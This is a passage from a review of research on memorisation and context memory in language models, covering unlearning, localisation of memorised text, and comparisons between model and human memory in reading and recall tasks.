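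To test whether the gradients had identified important weights, the researchers trained the model to stop reproducing memorised paragraphs while keeping its other continuations the same. Adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked better than adjusting every weight, and adjusting a random 0.1% did not work. Some other continuations still changed. Replacing the memorised text with a paraphrase was harder than removing it. Activation patching and the gradients identified different components.

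Eichin and colleagues studied how such memories form in Pythia models. For a small training update, they calculated the effect on a passage's loss as

change in loss = −|g| · |u| · cos(g, u)

The researchers added each passage to a training batch at saved stages of training and simulated the update. Here u is what the update subtracts from the weights, g is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the update, and cos(g, u) measures how well their directions agree. A positive value means the update makes the passage easier to predict.

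In Pythia-1B, passages that the model eventually memorised were more closely aligned with their own updates than passages it did not memorise. The cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages that occurred more than five times in training, about 0.25 for rarer memorised passages, and 0.18 for those the model did not memorise. Updates from other text tended to oppose the frequent passages but had almost no effect on the rare ones. This could explain why some passages need many repetitions to stay memorised through training while others need only a few.

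These effects were spread over the whole model but peaked in the lower layers. Yet setting a tiny fraction of the internal weights to zero stopped the model from reproducing the memorised passages, with little effect on its predictions of other text. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the reproduction.

One head is unlikely to store all of those passages. It more plausibly helps with a step common to recalling them, such as using a passage's opening to retrieve the rest. That step might also help the model copy from its context. Removing the head and testing the model on repeated random lists would show whether the head is specific to training text.

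### Do localisation methods find the right weights?

Nobody knows which weights store a naturally memorised passage, so Chang and colleagues created cases with a known answer. They trained a randomly chosen 0.1% or 1% of the weight vectors in a model's MLP blocks to memorise one new sentence, and kept all other weights fixed. They then tested how well five localisation methods could find the corresponding neurons. All five did far better than chance. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and each method could select 0.5%, the best method found more than 80% of the correct neurons in three of four models.

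They also tested the methods on passages that models had memorised in ordinary training, by removing the neurons each method selected. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.5% of neurons that the best method ranked highest lowered accuracy on the target passage by 58 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for random neurons. It also lowered accuracy on other memorised passages by 15 points. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons selected for one postal address often damaged the model's memory of other addresses. Either the method failed to isolate the right neurons, or the model uses some of the same neurons for related passages.

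Removing neurons from many layers erased a passage more effectively than removing the same number from one layer. The only exception was layer 1, where removal damaged other memorised passages too. This supports the view that storage is distributed, at least within the MLP blocks, the only parts tested.

Boglioni and colleagues used a similar approach to evaluate unlearning, which aims to make a model forget specific information. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could update only a random 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could update them all. After unlearning, they scored how closely the changes matched the weights that held the targeted details, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect separation.

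For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise standard method scored 0.515, while a method given the right weights scored 0.915. These results are consistent with the better ones from Chang and colleagues, whose methods searched for the neurons behind one known sentence. Unlearning methods are mainly meant to change the output, which they can do by altering many different weights. Both studies also confined information to weights chosen in advance, which ordinary training does not do.

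### When outputs and internal measures disagree

The method that scored 0.515 suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the precise method, which was given their location. A behavioural test alone would suggest that both had erased them. Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models briefly on details of other invented people and asked for the suppressed addresses up to 200 times each. More addresses resurfaced after the standard methods than after the precise one. For phone and licence numbers, however, the best standard method was as resistant to recovery as the precise one, so poor localisation does not always mean that the information is easy to recover.

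In conflict tests, internal measures can agree with the output without showing whether the answer came from the prompt or from training text. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer into word probabilities, as if it were the last layer. A clear preference for the real or false capital appeared only in the second half of the network. This measure must match the output by the last layer, because that layer produces the answer. It shows the layer at which a preference becomes readable, but the researchers know that the false capital, "London", came from the prompt only because they put it there.

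The source of an answer is hardest to identify when the context and training agree. If a prompt correctly states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and the model answers "Warsaw", the answer could come from the prompt, training, or both. Changing the statement to "London" shows which source the model follows when they conflict, but not how much each contributed to the original answer. Researchers also cannot assume that heads identified in conflict tests play the same role when the sources agree, since two of the four heads in Gemma reversed their effect when only the style of the false statement changed. A more direct test would keep the true statement and block attention to "Warsaw". If the model still gave the same answer, training would be sufficient to produce it, though the context might still have contributed in the intact model.

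## Comparisons with human memory

Language models and people both get worse at the N-back task as N grows, and both mistake lures for matches. The conclusion that models remember as people do combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Models and people make similar errors | Both do the same task, and their errors rise and fall under the same conditions |
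| Models predict human behaviour | A model's output improves predictions of new human data beyond simpler measures, such as word length and frequency |
| Models and people use the same mechanism | Internal evidence of how the model works, and human results that rival mechanisms would not produce |

Even two networks can make similar errors through different mechanisms. LSTMs with a small state and pretrained transformers both get worse at the N-back task as N grows, but only the LSTMs are short of storage.

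A model can also predict human behaviour without working as people do. Raccah and colleagues ask researchers to state a linking hypothesis, a formal mapping between part of a model and a well-defined aspect of cognition, and then test it on human data. They tested two such hypotheses with 100 people, half of whom had listened to a 965-word story. Both groups guessed the story's words one by one from the few words before each. Hearing the story helped more with words that had high surprisal under GPT-2 (R² = 0.17). GPT-2's attention weights had almost no relation to what people remembered.

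Surprisal therefore predicted an aspect of human memory, but the component that gives GPT-2 access to earlier words did not. A simple alternative explanation for the surprisal result is that people who had not heard the story could already guess many of the predictable words, so hearing it could not improve performance on those words as much.

The same issue arises with Centaur, a language model built to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no cognitive mechanism and could in principle fit data from any source. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has the whole history of an experiment in its context, whereas people retain about three or four items. It also describes Centaur as free of interference. That claim is harder to accept because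 many other models with long context windows show interference that nobody designed into them.

### Predicting a repeated passage

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, gave people and GPT-2 the same prediction task. They presented five passages of 52 to 107 words from spoken stories, each repeated two to four times in a row. One hundred people saw the words one at a time, for 400 milliseconds each. About every 13 words, the display stopped and showed the previous ten words, and participants had ten seconds to type the next one. The human score for a word was the share of people who typed exactly that word.

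People and GPT-2 did about equally well on the first presentation. People then improved modestly with each repetition, while GPT-2 was almost perfect from the second presentation on. For a 65-word passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy across words was 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third.

The falling correlation is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because once GPT-2 gets nearly every word right, its scores hardly vary and cannot correlate strongly with anything. The gap in accuracy is more convincing, especially since the researchers helped the human participants by telling them that passages would repeat and showing them the right word after each mistake.

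GPT-2's attention suggested a cause. From layer 6 of 12 onwards, some heads attended to the word that had followed the current one in an earlier presentation, as induction heads do. To weaken this long-distance copying, Vaidya and colleagues added a recency bias to the attention scores in one layer:

bias = α · k^(−c)

Here k is the distance in words. The researchers fitted α and c separately for each head so that GPT-2's accuracy would match people's. In one example, α is 0.373 and c is about 1, so the bias adds 0.37 to the previous word's score but only 0.006 to the score of a word 64 positions back. After softmax, this raises the previous word's weight by about 44% relative to the distant word's.

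The researchers fitted the bias on one passage and tested it on the other four. In layer 6, the bias raised the correlation with people by about 0.2 on later presentations but lowered it by about 0.03 on the first presentation. It also raised GPT-2's perplexity on other stories by more than 40%. In layer 9, the bias produced the largest gain in correlation and raised perplexity by only about 15%.

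This is good evidence that GPT-2's long-distance attention makes its predictions less humanlike. It is weaker evidence about which heads are responsible, because the recency bias helped in every layer, including those before the induction pattern appears. It also does not show that human memory works like attention with a recency bias, because any damage to copying could bring the model's near-perfect scores closer to human ones, and the study did not test other kinds of damage for comparison.

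### From number units to a prediction about people

Lakretz and colleagues used a mechanism they had found in a network to predict the network's errors, then tested the same predictions on people.

Their English LSTM had carried a subject's number to a distant verb with just two units. The corresponding Italian network relied most on a single unit, 815, which takes a positive value for a plural subject and a negative value for a singular one. It can therefore hold only one number at a time. Some sentences require two:

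The son that the girls next to the father love avoids …

The network has to hold the grammatical number of "son" until "avoids" while carrying the number of "girls" past "father" to "love". If unit 815 is holding the number of "son", only less reliable units are left for "girls", and the short-range units switch to the number of "father". The researchers therefore expected the network to fail on the inner verb, "love", but not on the outer verb, "avoids", even though "avoids" is further from its subject.

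They compared four sentence types, shown here in English translation. The subject and verb in question are either next to each other (short) or separated by another noun (long).

| Type | Example | Expected accuracy on the second subject's verb |
|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | Good |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Good |
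| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | No prediction |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Poor |

The network behaved as expected on 4,096 sentences of each type. In successive sentences, unit 815 returned to its baseline after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number, and the network made almost no errors. In nested sentences, the unit held the outer subject's number throughout. In most long nested sentences whose two subjects differed in number, the network chose the wrong form of the inner verb. If it had only lost the inner subject's number, it would have been right about half the time, so accuracy below 50% suggests that it was applying the outer subject's number to the inner verb.

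The human participants were 61 Italian-speaking psychology students. Each read 540 sentences, shown one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had a verb that didn't agree in number with its subject, and the rest were fillers, many with other kinds of mistake. The researchers counted an error when someone missed a wrong verb. Their main analysis used sentences in which the distracting noun was plural, because people tend to make more errors with plural distracting nouns.

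| Result | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched subjects do more harm on the inner verb than on the outer one, in long nested sentences | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.008) |
| This harm on the inner verb is greater in long nested sentences than in short ones | Yes (p < 0.001) | Not significantly |
| Accuracy on the inner verb of long nested sentences with mismatched subjects | Below chance | Above chance (p = 0.028) |

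People thus also found the inner verb harder, but their performance did not collapse as the network's did. The comparison with chance needs some care because the network chose between two verb forms, whereas people had to notice a wrong one. Someone inclined to accept sentences would miss many wrong verbs even if they remembered the subject.

The shared difficulty is also weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because another account predicts it too. In theories of cue-based retrieval, a reader who reaches a verb searches memory for a subject with matching features and sometimes retrieves the wrong noun. Lakretz and colleagues note that one such model predicts longer processing at inner verbs, which would fit more errors there. The effect of length followed more specifically from the network having few long-range units, but people did not clearly show this effect. They made somewhat more errors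 in the long sentences, so a smaller effect remains possible.

The researchers suggest that the difference may be one of degree. The network can track one long-distance dependency but fails on two, while people may manage two but fail on three. Testing this would require sentences with another level of nesting, which people find almost impossible to understand.

### Better models, worse predictions of reading

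The LSTM failed where people coped, but Oh and Linzen argue that most current models remember too well. In the 2026 version of their paper, they give this as the reason for a growing mismatch between models and human readers.

To test whether a model predicts reading, researchers fit a regression that estimates how long people spend on each word from properties such as its length and frequency. They then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the fit improves:

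ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it

Up to about 2021, studies found that language models with better next-word predictions also gave a larger ΔLL. Studies from about 2022 on, with larger transformers and more training text, found the reverse. Oh and Linzen tested models of different sizes at different stages of training and found that the fit to reading times first rose and then fell as next-word prediction improved. This happened both when people pressed a key to reveal each word and when researchers tracked their eye movements.

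They attribute this partly to models' memory for training text. Few readers can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but a model may give "Tupelo" a high probability and so predict that people will read it quickly. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Consistent with this explanation, one analysis found that models underestimated how much names slow readers down, and that the underestimate was greater for larger models. However, Oh and Linzen noted in their 2025 preprint that names made up only a small part of the reading data.

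The other part is memory for the context. Besides the results from repeated passages, Oh and Linzen cite evidence from sentences that strain human memory. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers slow down at "ate" more than a model's surprisal predicts. People also often accept "The keys on the table is rusty", an error that transformers make much less often.

The timing in training fits this account. *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (Thamma and Heilbron, 2025) cites earlier work that places the reversal at around 2 billion training tokens. The Pythia models learned to repeat word lists at about the same stage. But models also learn many other things at that stage, and Oh and Linzen call the evidence observational and preliminary.

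They propose training on amounts of text closer to human experience and removing facts that most readers would not know. They also suggest a training objective that gives partial credit for words similar to the right one, so that a model unsure of "Tupelo" would spread its predictions over other cities. For memory of the context, they recommend limiting what attention can retrieve or returning to recurrent networks. However, a network that compresses its past can also forget more than people do, as the Italian LSTM did.

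### Do models with limited memory fit people better?

If memory for the context is the problem, limiting it should improve the fit to reading times, but experiments give mixed results. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) supports the idea using ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens.

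Thamma and Heilbron found the opposite with a decay modelled more directly on human forgetting. They trained small transformers in which a word kept its full attention weight for the first few tokens and then faded:

share kept = 1 − x^(1/(eα))

Here x is how far back the word lies in the rest of the context window, from 0 to 1, and α sets the speed of forgetting. With α = 2, a word keeps 57% of its weight at x = 0.01, 35% at x = 0.1 and 12% at x = 0.5. The table shows how models with this decay and a ten-token buffer differed from models without decay, averaged over ten pairs in which both models had the same starting weights.

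| Training text | Accuracy on grammar test | ΔLL, self-paced reading | ΔLL, eye tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | +1.0 points | −176 | −17 |
| 100 million words | +2.3 points | −98 | −18 |

The two ΔLL columns are not comparable because the datasets differ in size. On both datasets, forgetting made the model a worse predictor of human reading, although it improved the model's grammar and slightly improved its next-word predictions. The buffer was essential to those improvements. Without it, forgetting began immediately, next-word prediction got worse, and the models made many spelling errors.

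The reading predictions worsened mostly on rare words. If memorised training text were the cause, the models should have underestimated how long people spend on those words, but Thamma and Heilbron found no sign of that.

*Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of limit using two model sizes, three training sets and six collections of reading times. Two of the limits, ALiBi and a fixed cut-off, depend only on distance, while the other two depend on the words in between. In one of the latter, the model learns a number between 0 and 1 for every word and multiplies a distant word's relative weight by the numbers for all the words that follow it. If three words have the values 0.9, 0.5 and 1, the distant word keeps 45% of its relative weight. This resembles interference more than decay, because one word can reduce the weight more than ten others.

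No limit significantly improved on an ordinary transformer. The fixed cut-offs were significantly worse in every setting, and ALiBi did better in only two of six. Limits that depend on the intervening words ranked first in five of the six, which is suggestive but could be due to chance.

Neither study directly tests a memory limit in a model that already predicts too well. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, models with lower perplexity still fitted people better (r = −0.92), so they had not reached the point where the relationship reverses. Thamma and Heilbron's models had broadly not reached it either, since those trained on more text fitted people better. Thamma and Heilbron also describe an earlier study in which a recency bias helped a pretrained GPT-2, but that study tuned the bias to the reading times, and the best bias was very small.

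### Using psychological terms for models

Borrowing a term from psychology is useful when it leads to a test. In the N-back experiments, calling the models' errors "interference" suggested that other letters were competing with the target, so weakening those letters should help. Weakening them helped much more than sharpening attention did. The idea came from research on people, but the test would have been just as informative if people turned out to do the task differently.

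On lists of changing values, all the models that Chattaraj and Raj tested suffered more from proactive than from retroactive interference. This is the reverse of the usual human pattern, and the difference was large (d = 1.73, in standard deviations). "Proactive interference" is an accurate name for the effect in models, but the name does not justify assuming the human explanation. Wang and Sun write that people's recall usually stops declining after a certain amount of interference, which psychologists attribute to people actively detaching old values from an item. In the models that Wang and Sun tested, accuracy kept falling as old values accumulated.

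"Decay" needs even more care because it names a cause. An LSTM's forget gate can make a stored value fade, but a standard transformer's stored representations do not fade with time. If a transformer's recall drops with distance, something else must be the cause, such as competition from the added text.

Part of the context maintenance and retrieval model, which psychologists developed to explain human recall, is mathematically identical to a simple form of attention. Psychologists cannot check the model by silencing one component of a person's memory, as researchers can with an attention head, so even this close formal match leaves a gap in the evidence about human memory.

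Differences in procedure also limit comparisons. People in the repeated-passage study saw each word briefly and knew that repetition was coming, while GPT-2 had the full text and no instructions. Oh and Linzen recommend measuring how people read stories that require them to recall a short list or a character's name. The stories would vary in the length of the list, the position of the item and the amount of text before it reappears. Armeni and colleagues gave GPT-2 similar stories about Mary's lists, so people and models could read the same texts without being told to remember anything. Letting some people look back at the first list would also show how much of the gap comes from the model's continued access to the text.
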